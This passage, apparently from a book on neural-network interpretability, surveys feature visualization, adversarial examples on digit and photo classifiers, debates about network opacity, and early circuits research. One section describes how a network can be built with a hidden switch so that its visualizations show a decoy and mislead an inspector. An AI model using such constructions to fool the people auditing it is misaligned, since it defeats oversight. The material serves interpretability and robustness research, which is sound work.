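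Zeiler and Fergus also took a measurement that didn't depend on interpreting pictures. They covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and compared how the network's features changed from dog to dog. In the fifth layer, the average disagreement in the direction of change was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly chosen regions. The network apparently treated one dog's eye as equivalent to another's, though eyes weren't labeled in its training. In the seventh layer, the difference between facial parts and random regions nearly vanished. Five photographs make a small sample, but this kind of measurement could have shown the researchers to be wrong.

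Simonyan and colleagues tested their slope pictures on a task with a known answer, locating the named object in a photograph. They entered guesses based on the slopes in the 2013 ImageNet contest. With five guesses allowed, they were wrong 46.4% of the time, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which came from a system trained to locate objects. Their network had learned only from the names of objects, yet its slopes contained a good deal of information about position. The result concerns class scores, though, and is little evidence of whether pictures of hidden units are accurate.

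A more direct test of those pictures is whether they help people predict a unit's responses. A volunteer looks at pictures for one unit, then chooses which of two new photographs activates it more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Judy Borowski and colleagues compared synthetic images with natural examples in this way in 2021 and found that the natural examples helped people more. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues took up the same comparison in 2021 and 2023. The advantage of natural examples weakened the case for synthetic images, whose appeal had been that they show what a unit actually responds to. Collecting photographs that excite the unit is also easier and needs no regularization.

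With natural examples, a person can predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs by matching overall appearance, without knowing which part of the scene matters. Someone who had seen only the nine photographs for the grass map might choose correctly between two new ones because one was an outdoor scene, and then be wrong about a lawn-coloured carpet. Synthetic images can separate a feature from the things that usually accompany it. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the method, lists the control it gives over an image's content among its advantages for such experiments. On this view, natural examples are better for predicting how a unit will respond to familiar images, while synthetic ones are better for suggesting experiments.

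Robert Geirhos and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in 2023 by building networks whose visualizations have nothing to do with how they normally behave. A short formula shows that such a network is possible. Let $f(x)$ be what a unit really computes, let $d(x)$ be a decoy, and let $g(x)$ be a switch that is 1 for photographs and 0 for the noise from which a search begins:

$$a(x) = g(x)\,f(x) + \big(1 - g(x)\big)\,d(x)$$

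On every photograph the unit's activation is $f(x)$. When a search starts from noise, the switch is at 0, so the search increases the decoy's value and can end with a clear picture of a flower even though the unit detects cars. Searches from nine starting points would give nine flowers, so agreement between them doesn't show that the picture is right. The photographs that activate the unit most would reveal the trick, because they would show cars.

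A defender of the pictures can fairly reply that somebody has to put the switch there, and that a network built to deceive is poor evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way. This objection matters a great deal if the question is whether the pictures are usually right, but much less if someone wants to use them to certify a network supplied by a stranger. The four-pixel unit also shows that a milder version of the problem can occur without deception. The search still finds stripes, even though the unit's response to them has nothing to do with its work on smooth images. However, units somewhere in the network must compute a switch like $g$, so a person who traced the weights leading into the car detector would find a second set of connections that the picture gave no reason to expect.

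## Images that fool digit networks, 2013–2019

A network that scores 99% on the MNIST test images has learned a rule that works on digits people have written. The score doesn't show which rule, because many rules that agree on those 10,000 images disagree on others. From 2013 onwards, researchers made images that exposed this disagreement, such as a 4 that people still read as a 4 but a network reads as something else.

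### Units and mixtures of units

People who drew pictures of hidden units had assumed that a single unit is the natural thing to examine. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this on a convolutional network trained on MNIST. For one hidden unit at a time, they collected the test digits that activated it most. They then did the same for random mixtures of units. If $\phi_1(x), \dots, \phi_n(x)$ are the activations in a layer for image $x$, and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are random weights, the mixture's score is

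$$v_1\phi_1(x) + v_2\phi_2(x) + \dots + v_n\phi_n(x)$$

A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

The digits that most strongly activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another shared a straight diagonal. The top digits for random mixtures of units also shared features, such as a loop at the lower left for one mixture and a round stroke at the upper right for another. Szegedy and colleagues could see no difference in quality between the sets for single units and those for mixtures, and they found the same with a network trained on photographs. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual units. The later idea of superposition, in which a network stores features as directions in that space, is one possible explanation.

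The researchers judged the rows by eye, and most of the printed rows contain only one, two or three different digits. Anyone who looks at nine 2s in a row will find a stroke they share. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that random mixtures mean anything, but it is a good reason to distrust a label such as "detects lower loops" based only on the images that activate a unit most strongly.

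### Small changes, different answers

The same paper introduced adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a digit, and measured its size as the root mean square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, misclassified only 1.64% of ordinary test digits. Changes averaging 0.058 made it misclassify every digit in its training set.

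Random changes did far less harm. Noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same digits. With noise of size 1, people could hardly read the images, yet the networks still classified 51% of them correctly. The networks tolerated random noise well but were extremely sensitive to changes in a few particular directions, and the test images almost never contain such changes.

These directions were partly the same for different networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves and trained a network of the same layout on each. They altered test digits to fool the first network, then scaled all the changes to size 0.1. The second network misread 43% of the altered digits, compared with 2.7% of digits with random noise of the same size, so the mistakes can't all be accidents of one training run.

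As a possible explanation, Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are like the rational numbers, so rare that a random draw almost never hits one, yet found next to nearly every image. One of their own results suggested a different explanation, since changes of 0.062 fooled a classifier with no hidden layer, and these were about as small as the changes that fooled the deeper network.

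### How 784 small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples need no strange pockets, only addition. Unrestricted pictures of units fill with static for the same reason, because many tiny changes each add a little to the total. If every pixel shifts by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the input of a unit with weights $w$ rises by

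$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i) = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert w_i\rvert = \varepsilon\,m\,n$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. Take an MNIST image of 784 pixels, a shift of 0.1 and an average weight of 0.05:

$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 784 = 3.92$$

If the unit's total was −2, it is now 1.92, and the sigmoid takes its activation from 0.12 to 0.87. In a 3-by-3 image, the same shift would add only 0.045. (A real image allows somewhat less than 3.92, because a blank pixel can't go below 0.)

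The sum also explains why random noise is much less harmful. If each pixel shifts up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the products cancel. With 784 weights of size 0.05, the typical change is $0.1 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.14$, which is 28 times smaller than if all the products had the same sign.

This account is exact for a classifier with one layer, and Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on one that distinguishes 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% when they shifted each pixel by 0.25, although people could still read the digits. They also displayed the signs of the weights as an image, which showed the most damaging change possible. In their judgement, the image had no recognizable connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7. A deep network that classified all ten digits got 89.4% of the test digits wrong after shifts of the same size, with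 an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that deep networks behave enough like a one-layer classifier for the same addition to work, and they gave two kinds of evidence. When they moved an image steadily further in the harmful direction, the wrong answer persisted over a wide range, which is hard to reconcile with wrong answers occurring only in tiny isolated pockets. When a deep network and a one-layer classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that this left some of the shared mistakes unexplained.

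*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear account as "currently generally accepted". A ReLU network computes an exact weighted sum of its pixels as long as no unit switches on or off, so it consists of many linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account directly by counting the pieces between an image and its altered version. The two images lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more joins than a path in a random direction. The paper concluded that the basic assumption of the linear account is false.

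That conclusion is fair if the assumption is that both images lie on one piece. But a count of joins doesn't measure how sharply the network bends at each one. A path can cross many joins while the slope hardly changes at any of them, and the small contributions would still mostly add up. The arithmetic for one-layer classifiers holds either way, and it shows that a digit reader with no hidden layers can be both accurate and easily fooled.

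### Static that reads as a 5

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that a network classified as digits but that people saw as static, unlike an altered 4, which still looks like a 4. The network was a version of LeNet with an error rate of 0.94% on MNIST. The researchers had hoped to get recognizable digits. They started from random pixels, made random changes, and kept whichever images the network labelled with more confidence. Within 50 rounds, they had images for all ten digits that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence.

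The figure of 99.99% is less impressive than it sounds. Such a network turns its ten output scores $z_0, \dots, z_9$ into confidences that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Confidence depends only on the differences between the scores, as in the earlier example of a dog and a cat. A score of just 1.4 for a 1 gives a confidence of 99.99% if the other nine scores are −10. High confidence therefore means that the network scores the image much higher as a 1 than as any other digit, which can be true even if the image barely resembles a 1. Nguyen and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their results. Training divides the space of all possible images among ten labels, and nearly all of that space is far from any digit.

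In a second experiment they built images with a method that favours symmetry and repetition. The images still didn't look like digits, but those the network classified as a 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those it classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Similar patterns appeared in 50 further runs. Goodfellow and colleagues objected to reading too much into the structure of fooling images, since it partly reflects the search method. They fed random noise to a deep digit network, and it was more than 50% confident of some digit for 98% of the images. It classified nearly half of these as 5s and none as 8s. The search probably does explain why the bars are tidy, but it doesn't favour any digit over another, so the repeated appearance of vertical bars for 1 is evidence about the network. The network had apparently learned that a vertical bar counts towards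 a 1, but not that the rest of the image should be blank.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to teach the network that such images are not digits, much as the designers of the 1996 cheque reader had given it a class for rubbish. They added an eleventh class for fooling images, retrained the network, and searched again. They found new fooling images as easily as before, even after 15 rounds of this, when the eleventh class made up a quarter of the training set. The same method worked much better on a network for photographs, whose median confidence in fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7% after one round. The researchers suspected that their artificial patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from pen strokes.

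### A first layer of thresholds

The best case of someone explaining this kind of behaviour from the weights came from a network that resisted it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a convolutional network on digits that they kept altering to make them as hard as possible for the network at that moment. The training procedure looked for parameters $\theta$ that solve

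$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lvert\delta_i\rvert \le 0.3} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the error on an image $x$ with label $y$, and $\delta$ is a change of at most 0.3 to each pixel. After ordinary training, the same layout read 99.2% of normal test digits but only 6.4% of altered ones. After the new training it read 98.8% of normal digits, and 89.3% under the most damaging changes that the group tried.

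The network was small enough for the group to look through most of its parameters. Its first layer had 32 kernels, but the network used only three, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. A kernel with one weight can't detect an edge or a stroke. It copies the image, multiplied by a constant, and with the bias and the ReLU that follow it becomes a threshold on single pixels. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives approximate formulas for the three in one of the group's networks, and they make the mechanism easy to follow:

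| Pixel value | ReLU(0.6(x − 0.3)) | ReLU(1.34(x − 0.3)) | ReLU(0.86(x − 0.7)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank raised to 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ink lowered to 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Ink, 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

Most of an MNIST image is blank, and a change of up to 0.3 on a blank pixel disappears, so it can't add to the sum that Goodfellow and colleagues described. Ink pixels still vary, but they never drop to the level of blank ones. Both of the group's robust networks learned to remove changes to blank pixels through training on altered digits, without being programmed to do so.

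The explanation also predicts that the resistance should end once a blank pixel can rise above 0.3, because the first two filters then begin to pass the change on. Accuracy did fall sharply just beyond that limit. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) likewise used this interpretation of the kernels as a reason to test the network with larger changes than it had trained on.

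Nor should thresholds help against a change that turns a few blank pixels fully black, since a pixel at 1 passes all three filters. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested this. For each network they recorded the smallest change that fooled it on a typical digit, measured once as the largest shift in any pixel and once as the number of pixels altered:

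| Network | Accuracy on normal digits | Typical shift needed | Typical number of pixels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 0.08 | 9 |
| The same with pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 0.34 | 11 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 0.34 | 4 |
| One drawing model for each digit | 99.0% | 0.23 | 22 |

Changing four pixels was enough to fool Mądry and colleagues' robust network, fewer than for the ordinary one. Rounding every pixel to black or white gave the same typical resistance to small shifts in pixel values. With shifts of up to 0.3, however, the network using rounded pixels read 64% of the digits correctly, compared with 88% for the robust network. The robust network also gave confident labels to meaningless images. Schott and colleagues concluded that it had not learned features more like the ones people use.

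*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* uses the thresholds in the first layer to explain a misleading measurement. Mądry and colleagues had also tested their network against changes limited by their total size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The typical change needed to fool the network appeared to be above 5. Schott and colleagues, using methods that don't rely on slopes, found that 1.4 was enough, against 1.1 for the ordinary network. A blank pixel below a threshold has a slope of zero, so a test that follows slopes leaves it unchanged, even though a large enough change would greatly affect the output.

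This explains a behaviour from the weights, and the explanation passes a test on new kinds of input. But it covers only the first step, not how the second layer recognizes a 7 from three thresholded copies of the image. Mądry and colleagues also failed to build the resistance by hand. When they put the features they had found into a network without the special training, a simple attack fooled it on every test image. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that the number of thresholding filters in such networks has no consistent relation to how well they perform.

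The last row of the table comes from a different kind of reader, designed by Schott and colleagues, which has a separate model of how people draw each digit. It finds the closest match that each model can produce, then picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. The changes that fooled it often made the image look like something between two digits, so a person could see why the reader had made the mistake. The group warned that a better attack might still exist, especially since the design makes slopes hard to compute.

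### Faults in the network or patterns in the data

Most of these researchers treated adversarial examples as defects. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are often responding correctly to patterns that really do predict the label but that people can't see. They call a feature $f$ useful if it agrees with the label $y$ (+1 or −1) on average, and robust if it still does after the worst small change:

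$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_\delta\, y\,f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A simple example shows how a feature can be useful but not robust. Suppose there are two kinds of image, and each of the 784 pixels averages 0.52 in one kind and 0.48 in the other, with independent random variation of 0.3. No one would see a difference between the kinds. A guess based on one pixel is right about 53% of the time, and a guess based on the sum of all 784 is right about 97% of the time. But if someone shifts every pixel by 0.04 towards the other kind, the guess based on the sum is wrong about 97% of the time. The small changes add up as they do in the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues. Ilyas and colleagues offered a reason why training would choose weights that make them add up.

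Their main experiment used photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly so that an existing network misclassified it, then labelled it with the network's wrong answer. A picture that was still obviously a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right, so the invisible changes must have contained information about the real classes, such as what distinguishes cats.

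The experiment is strong evidence against one rival explanation, that the sensitivity comes from accidents in a limited training set. Such accidents wouldn't help a network classify new photographs. The experiment has less bearing on the 2018 argument by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues that learning to resist small changes takes more examples than learning to classify.

Critics found gaps in the argument by Ilyas and colleagues. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that in one version of the experiment, which used random labels, faint traces of ordinary, robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The objection is weaker for the harsher version, where the visible features count against the right answer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that reflect no pattern in the data, and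 a network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that other causes exist. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they also granted that a network need not pick up every fragile pattern in the data. But they maintained that the data are part of the cause, because they had made networks more robust by changing only the training images.

Others attribute such images to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If images formed a random cloud in 784 dimensions, with each pixel varying independently by a standard deviation of $\sigma$, two typical images would be about $40\sigma$ apart. If a classifier got 1% of them wrong, at least half of all images would lie within $2.33\sigma$ of a mistake, however the mistakes were arranged. On this view, even a small error rate puts a mistake close to almost every image, whatever features the network uses.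 The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites similar evidence from work by Justin Gilmer and colleagues on spheres in many dimensions. But real digits don't form such a cloud. The argument also applies to any reader that makes mistakes, including a person, so it can't by itself explain why people and networks differ.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) continued the dispute by questioning whether the invisible patterns are useful features, since Ilyas and colleagues had extracted them with networks trained on labels. A pattern that helped only networks trained that way would reflect the training method as much as what cats look like.

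Schott and colleagues' results suggest that invisible patterns matter less for digits. Rounding every pixel to black or white destroys any information in faint shades of grey, but it lowered the ordinary network's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.5%. Digit networks hardly need those shades, even if ordinary training makes the networks sensitive to them. Changing about 11 pixels still fooled the network when its images were rounded, so at least some of its mistakes came from how it used plain black and white.

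## The classroom digit network as an example of opacity, 2013–2024

Between 2013 and 2024, a beginners' exercise, training a neural network to recognize handwritten digits, became a standard illustration of how opaque such networks are. It suits this purpose because a student can train the network in a few minutes, draw the weights of its first hidden layer as pictures, and find little in them that makes sense, although it is less clear what this implies about the network.

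In the first chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen used the idea that hidden units detect pieces of a digit to explain why the network has ten output units when four could encode the answer in binary. In binary, 8 is 1000 and 9 is 1001, so the unit for the leading place would have to switch on only for 8s and 9s. No simple shape distinguishes that pair from the other digits, whereas a quarter of a ring is decent evidence for a 0. Ten outputs do work better in practice, which is consistent with the idea but doesn't confirm it. Later in the chapter, Nielsen described the trained network's performance as "somewhat mysterious" because the weights had been found automatically and came with no explanation.

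3Blue1Brown's 2017 lessons raised the same hope, that the first layer would detect edges, and then checked it. In *Analyzing our neural network*, the network with two hidden layers of 16 units classifies about 96% of new digits correctly, or about 98% after some changes to the hidden layers. But its first-layer weights don't look like edges. The lesson describes them as "almost random", with a few loose patterns and blobs. The network also classifies an image of random pixels as a 5, as confidently as it does a real 5.

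The lesson attributes much of the problem to the training, in which every image contained a centred digit of a standard size and the error measure never rewarded uncertain answers. It also suggests an experiment in which the reader draws a 3, slowly extends it into an 8, and looks for the hidden units that change as the answer changes. This is a better way to study a unit than looking at its weights, because it connects the unit to the network's answer. The lesson has since become course material in the University of Washington's *Neural Networks* (2024), which shows students the first video while their computers train a network with the same two hidden layers.

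### Burrell's 25 hidden units

Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, brought the classroom network into the debate about regulating algorithms with her article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). She distinguished three kinds of opacity. The first arises when companies and governments keep an algorithm secret to protect themselves, and the second arises because reading code is a specialized skill. The third comes from how machine learning works and the scale at which people use it, and it affects even a programmer who has all the code. The article reached readers outside programming. A reading group for a workshop on human-computer interaction summarized it in Virginia Tech's *Algorithms That Make You Think* (2019), and the H2O online casebook *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists it as optional reading.

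Burrell illustrated the third kind with a digit network from Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course. The exercise's script, *Machine Learning Online Class*, specifies 400 inputs, 25 hidden units and ten outputs, which makes 10,285 weights and biases. A blogger's write-up, *Neural Networks Learning* (2018), gives the size of the data as 5,000 images of 20 by 20 pixels. (Burrell described the images as 8 by 8, which would give each hidden unit 64 incoming weights instead of 400.)

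She plotted the incoming weights of all 25 hidden units as small pictures and found no recognizable parts of digits in them. When she trained the network a second time, the weights were different. She concluded that the network does not divide the task into parts that people recognize, such as finding a horizontal bar or a closed oval.

In his instructions for the exercise, Ng asks students to draw the same kind of picture, but tells them to expect units that roughly detect strokes and other patterns. A teacher and a careful outsider could read such pictures in opposite ways, which raises doubts about how much the pictures can show.

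### What pictures of weights leave out

Weights can look random and still follow a clear rule. Suppose someone shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way, then shuffles each first-layer unit's weights to match. Each weighted sum still adds the same products, in a different order, so the network's answers don't change. A unit that detected vertical strokes before the shuffle still detects them, but a picture of its weights now looks like static. The shuffle would not affect training either because, as 3Blue1Brown points out, the procedure doesn't use information about which pixels are next to each other.

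Nobody shuffled the pixels in the classroom network, so its speckle must have other causes. One is that many weights hardly train. Nielsen's code computes the slope of the error for each first-layer weight as

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w_i} = \delta\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the pixel's value and $\delta$ is how fast the error rises with the unit's total input. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 3, a pixel at 0.8 changes its weight by 0.24, while a blank pixel leaves its weight unchanged. More than 60 of the 784 MNIST pixels, mostly in the corners, are blank in every training image. Their weights therefore finish training at exactly the random values they started with, unless the program also penalizes large weights, as Ng's exercise does. Other pixels near the border contain ink in only a few images, so their weights barely move.

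Weights for pixels in the middle of the image can also stay close to their starting values. Nielsen's program draws its starting weights at random with a typical size of 1. For a digit with 100 fully inked pixels, a hidden unit's starting total has a typical size of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. The sigmoid is almost flat that far from zero, so $\delta$ is tiny and the weights change slowly.

The untrained weights may partly explain the confident 5. If 60 pixels are blank in every training image, they add nothing to a unit's total during training. In an image of random values between 0 and 1, with starting weights of this size, the same pixels typically shift the total by about $\sqrt{60/3} \approx 4.5$, enough to move an activation from 0.5 to 0.99. Training could not have corrected this, because no training image had ink in those pixels.

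Speckle also survives because, as with the four-pixel unit whose best image was striped, very different weights can give nearly the same response when neighbouring pixels have similar values. Take a unit that adds up two neighbouring pixels, each varying around its average with a standard deviation of 0.3, and give them a correlation of 0.9. How much the sum of the two weights and the difference between them matter depends on these two variances:

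$$0.09 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.171, \qquad 0.09 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.009$$

If the unit learns by gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 1, each step removes 17.1% of the remaining error in the sum but only 0.9% of that in the difference. After 20 steps, about 2% of the original error in the sum is left, compared with 83% of the error in the difference. By then the unit responds almost correctly, but its two weights may still look unrelated.

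The sign of a weight can also mislead. If the same two pixels have weights of 3 and −1, a picture of the weights shows one bright square and one dark one. But the covariance of the second pixel with the unit's total is $0.09 \times (3 \times 0.9 - 1) = 0.153$, so on real images the unit tends to be more active when that pixel contains ink. Adding ink to the second pixel alone would still lower the total. The picture correctly shows the effect of changing one pixel, but it is a poor guide to which digits activate the unit.

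Finally, a unit's role depends on its outgoing weights, as Lehky and Sejnowski had found in 1988. For sigmoid units, even turning a picture into its own negative can make no difference. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, a unit with outgoing weight $v$, feeding a unit with bias $c$, contributes

$$v\,\sigma(z) + c = -v\,\sigma(-z) + (c + v)$$

Someone could therefore reverse the signs of the unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights, adjust the next layer's biases, and get the same answers.

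This also makes Burrell's second training run harder to interpret. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, and Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, notes that ten items can be arranged in more than 3.5 million equivalent ways. For 25 hidden units, reordering and sign reversal give $25! \times 2^{25}$, about $5 \times 10^{32}$, different lists of weights that compute the same function. Two trained networks probably differ in other ways too, but different weights alone don't show that they use different methods. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's three NETtalk networks had completely different weights but grouped sounds in nearly the same way.

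### What the exercise does establish

Burrell's study shows that a person with complete access to a small digit network can look at its first-layer weights and still not know how it reads digits. She needed this point for the debate about regulation, because a law requiring companies to publish their code would address secrecy and better education would help with technical illiteracy, but neither would make the 25 pictures of those weights meaningful. Her second run also shows that a description of one hidden unit may not apply to the next network trained with the same code.

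Her conclusion that the network doesn't divide the task into recognizable parts goes further than this evidence. The parts could be spread over several units, so that no single picture would show them, or they could be hidden under speckle. Connecting every hidden unit to every pixel does not in itself prevent recognizable parts from forming. The University of Toronto lecture slide *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units* shows such a network that learned mostly local features, though its task was to redraw 2s. From 2023, researchers also made digit networks whose weights people can read.

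### The recipe as the explanation

Because trained weights are hard to read, Lillicrap and Kording proposed that a network's layout, error measure and learning rule may be the best explanation of it that people can have for now, since each fits into a few equations. They regard compactness as necessary for understanding, at least so far. To show why trained weights may not compress, they give the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones, but nobody could derive these facts from a general principle.

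They also prefer the recipe for practical reasons. Someone who has it can change it and build a network for another task, but the finished weights alone are useful for little except running the network on the task it already performs.

Lillicrap and Kording question whether networks or brains can be summarized like a gas, whose temperature and pressure are enough for accurate predictions without describing every atom. They argue that atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose the effects of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry effects of the animal's whole life. They allow that simple domains may be easier, such as the reflex that moves the eyes to compensate for head movements, and they don't rule out that someone will eventually understand a network trained on photographs. A digit network is presumably harder to understand than the reflex and easier than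 a photograph network.

Lillicrap and Kording's recipe is short only because it leaves out the training images. The 60,000 in MNIST contain about 47 million pixel values, roughly 3,600 times the 13,002 parameters in 3Blue1Brown's network. Lillicrap and Kording accept this and say that people can communicate the principles but not the data. A harder problem for their view is that Burrell's two networks ended up with different weights after the same exercise. The recipe explains why both should read digits reasonably well. But if only one misreads an unusual 4, the difference must come from the weights, and nobody could explain it from the recipe without repeating the training.

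### Size, order and two kinds of opacity

Søgaard distinguishes two easily confused kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts can't say, upon inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they can't say how its parameters resulted from the training data. Burrell's unreadable pictures are evidence of inference-opacity. The different weights from her second run are better evidence of training-opacity, because they show that the result depended on chance events in training, such as the random start.

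He then asks which of five common properties can cause each kind: size, continuous values, nonlinearity, hidden variables without a defined meaning, and training on small batches in a particular order. To test a property, he adds it to a model that people find transparent, such as a small decision tree, and sees whether the model becomes opaque.

Nonlinearity does not pass this test. Søgaard gives an example with two steps similar to ReLU. The first turns $x$ into $f = 3x + 4$ if $x$ is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone. The second returns $4f + 3$ if $f$ is above 15 and otherwise returns $x$. Together they give

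$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x & x \le 15 \\ 4x + 3 & 15 < x \le 30 \\ 12x + 19 & x > 30 \end{cases}$$

which a patient reader can follow. Hidden variables are not enough either, because people cope well with combined quantities such as momentum, the product of mass and velocity. Size does pass. A decision tree with millions of nested questions would defeat any reader, even though each question is simple. Søgaard therefore concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity, and he suggests as a bold hypothesis that no small model has it.

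Training-opacity comes from the order of the training data. Even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if each parameter depends on the order of thousands of examples and nobody recorded that order. Søgaard exempts training procedures that are guaranteed to reach the same result in any order.

Søgaard bases his test on his own judgement of what seems clear, not on experiments with readers. The number of parameters is also an awkward measure of size. Burrell's network has 10,285 parameters, too many for anyone to keep in mind. But if someone could accurately describe each of its 25 hidden units in a sentence, those sentences and the 250 weights leading to the outputs would fit on a few pages. The relevant measure is the length of the shortest accurate explanation, which can't be determined from the parameter count. Søgaard comes close to this view when he discusses remedies. He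 compares explaining a network to summarizing *The Lord of the Rings*, since a shorter summary is easier to read but leaves more out. Deleting 95% of a network's parameters often reduces accuracy only slightly, but a network that began with a million would still have 50,000.

He also asks what people are comparing networks with. In his example, a doctor happens to have seen sleep apnea only in patients with bushy eyebrows, and she diagnoses it in another patient who has them. She may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her, and no one else can check. With a network, someone could at least change the eyebrows in the input and rerun the same calculation.

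### "Nobody actually understands"

By 2023, people were making the same argument about language models with billions of parameters. Welsh (2023), in *The End of Programming*, predicted that trained AI systems would replace most conventional programs, and said that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". In slides for a talk hosted by the Association for Computing Machinery, he called this a "dirty secret". He pointed out that people had discovered by experiment, not by design, that language models can reason through a problem in written steps. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers can measure everything inside these models but still agree on little about how to explain it.

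W. B. Langdon objected in a letter that nobody understands large conventional software either. Some systems exceed a billion lines of code, and their original authors have often left, yet people use them profitably every day. Welsh agreed that modern software is extremely complex. Langdon's comparison is a good argument that people can use a system without understanding all of it. It is a weaker argument that the two cases are alike, because a programmer can usually open one function in a large program and work out what it is for. Burrell couldn't work out what the hidden units were for in a network small enough for a student exercise.

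In Communications of the ACM, Robin Hill, a lecturer at the University of Wyoming, questioned the expectation behind Welsh's complaint. She saw no reason why a network that recognizes dogs should have a unit for a wet nose, though people are puzzled when it doesn't. She argued that people may not know which features they use themselves, and someone who claims to recognize dogs by their fur may be going by their gait. Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile and phlegm, and it would be astonishing to find units for those in a network. Hill called the search for meaningful units misguided and described deep learning as "a complex data-gobbling number-crunching white box".

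Hill and Welsh disagree less than they appear to. By "white box", Hill means the training procedure and the arithmetic, which Welsh never claimed were unknown. His complaint is about how the resulting weights produce particular answers. Hill's argument is a good reason not to be surprised by the blobs in 3Blue1Brown's network, but it doesn't make the search for meaningful units pointless, because a feature can be useful for prediction without having an everyday name. If one of those blobs changes the network's answer from 3 to 8 when a reader closes the gaps on the left, the drawing experiment can reveal it.

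## From pictures of units to circuits in image networks, 2018–2024

The largest search for meaningful units took place in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google researchers built to sort photographs into the ImageNet classes. Feature visualization had produced pictures of what many of its units respond to. In 2018, Chris Olah began tracing each unit's weights back to the units before it to try to explain how the network computes those responses. By 2020, he was doing this with a team at OpenAI.

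Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out three claims to guide the work:

1. The basic parts of a network are features, and each feature is a direction in a layer's activations.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks.

A direction is a fixed mixture of units, such as 0.8 of one plus 0.6 of another. Szegedy and colleagues had compared such mixtures with single units in 2013. Often a single unit is enough. Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong.

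The first two claims depend on each other, because a weight between two hidden units means little without knowing what both units detect. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compared reading such weights to reading a program whose variables have no names. His team used each unit's picture to label it, then read the weights between labeled units.

### Ten units that respond to curves

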